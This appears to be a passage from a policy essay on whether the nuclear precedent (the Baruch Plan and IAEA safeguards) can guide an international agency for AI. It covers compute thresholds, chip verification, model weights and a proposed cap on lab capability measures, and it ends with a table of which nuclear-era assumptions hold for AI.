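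Delay was not inherent in the IAEA's method, which supports Belfield's case. The Board rewrote its rules in about a year once both superpowers wanted it to, because the Statute had left the procedures to the Board. An AI agreement could likewise let a technical board change the compute threshold without a new treaty. Anthropic lowered its own recommended threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations within about a year, and a threshold that every parliament had to ratify could not have been changed that quickly.

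The larger risk is that an AI crisis may do serious harm before governments can learn from it. Iraq's programme ended before it produced a bomb, so governments had a chance to repair the system. Starting with a weak system is still better than waiting for an agreement on ownership that no major power is seeking, provided that governments do not treat the first version as sufficient.

### How much one case can support

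Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from the years 1944 to 1951. A frightening technology can briefly make radical proposals respectable, but their supporters have different motives, some of them cynical. Supporters who think mainly in terms of national power may be essential. Scientists can shape a plan, though opponents will call them naive. Other lessons are that secrecy damages the discussion, public opinion matters but is often poorly informed, and officials usually muddle through. Agreement is hard to reach, and a government can lose secrets, allies or bargaining power just by seeking it.

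Truman appointed Baruch largely because Congress liked him, and soon regretted it. American scientists spent much of 1946 arguing over the domestic atomic energy law, which left them less time for the international plan. Governments now debating national AI laws may also have less time for international agreements on AI.

The authors also warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case and that its failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. This weakens both the claim that the failure shows international ownership cannot work and the claim that a better offer would have succeeded. If Stalin would have refused any plan, his refusal reveals little about the merits of this one.

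They list several differences between AI and nuclear technology: private companies lead AI development, the barriers to entry are lower, the risk of accidents is harder to picture than a mushroom cloud, and verification looks more difficult. Another difference, openness, has since narrowed. In 2021 they described AI as much more open than early nuclear research, but McCandlish says the leading laboratories now generally keep their training compute secret.

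Hatz collects similar criticisms of an "IAEA for AI", including the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and the speed at which AI changes. Belfield had already answered some of them. Some critics call AI intangible, and he replies that training needs enormous and expensive equipment. That answer was stronger in 2024 than it is after Anthropic's figures. Others object that governments disagree about the risks, and he replies that testing will supply evidence, which is reasonable as long as companies give testers access.

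Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful without supplying a blueprint, because it can provide concepts such as deterrence, warn against particular mistakes, and make bold options thinkable. Her review probably makes the analogy look more productive than it is, because she excluded works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or make recommendations. The precedent for bold options is also limited. Truman's government seriously proposed international ownership, which shows that a great power can make such an offer, but not that others will accept it or that the system would work.

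### Which inferences hold

| Assumption from the nuclear case | How it fares for AI | Evidence that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can count a scarce input | Partly holds: chips are countable, but a violator needs fewer each year | Figures showing that the most dangerous capabilities do, or do not, need very large clusters |
| Existing stocks can be measured | Fails for weights; future training remains open to control | Leading developers, including Chinese ones, stop publishing weights and prove they can prevent theft |
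| Detection leaves time to act | Fails for periodic visits and referrals to the Security Council | A successful trial of remote checks, or of limits built into chips, in working data centres |
| Useful supplies attract members | Holds for most countries, but not for the United States and China | Chinese factories fall further behind, or both governments come to fear the same accident |
| Control must come before a second power catches up | Doubtful: the monopoly did not produce agreement | Signs that a small lead grows by itself once AI does most of the research |
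| A weak agency can grow strong | Sometimes holds, over decades | An early agreement whose board tightens the rules within a year or two |

The figures on chips are the easiest to get, since a few companies already have them. Kaplan published a record of how well Anthropic's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in response to a similar release by OpenAI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories agree not to pass set levels on such measures until they can understand and monitor their models better. This agreement would limit what a model can do rather than the chips used to train it, so developers could not get around it with better algorithms. But these measures do not cover what a model learns in later training, and inspectors would have to test the model itself, so they would need to know it exists.
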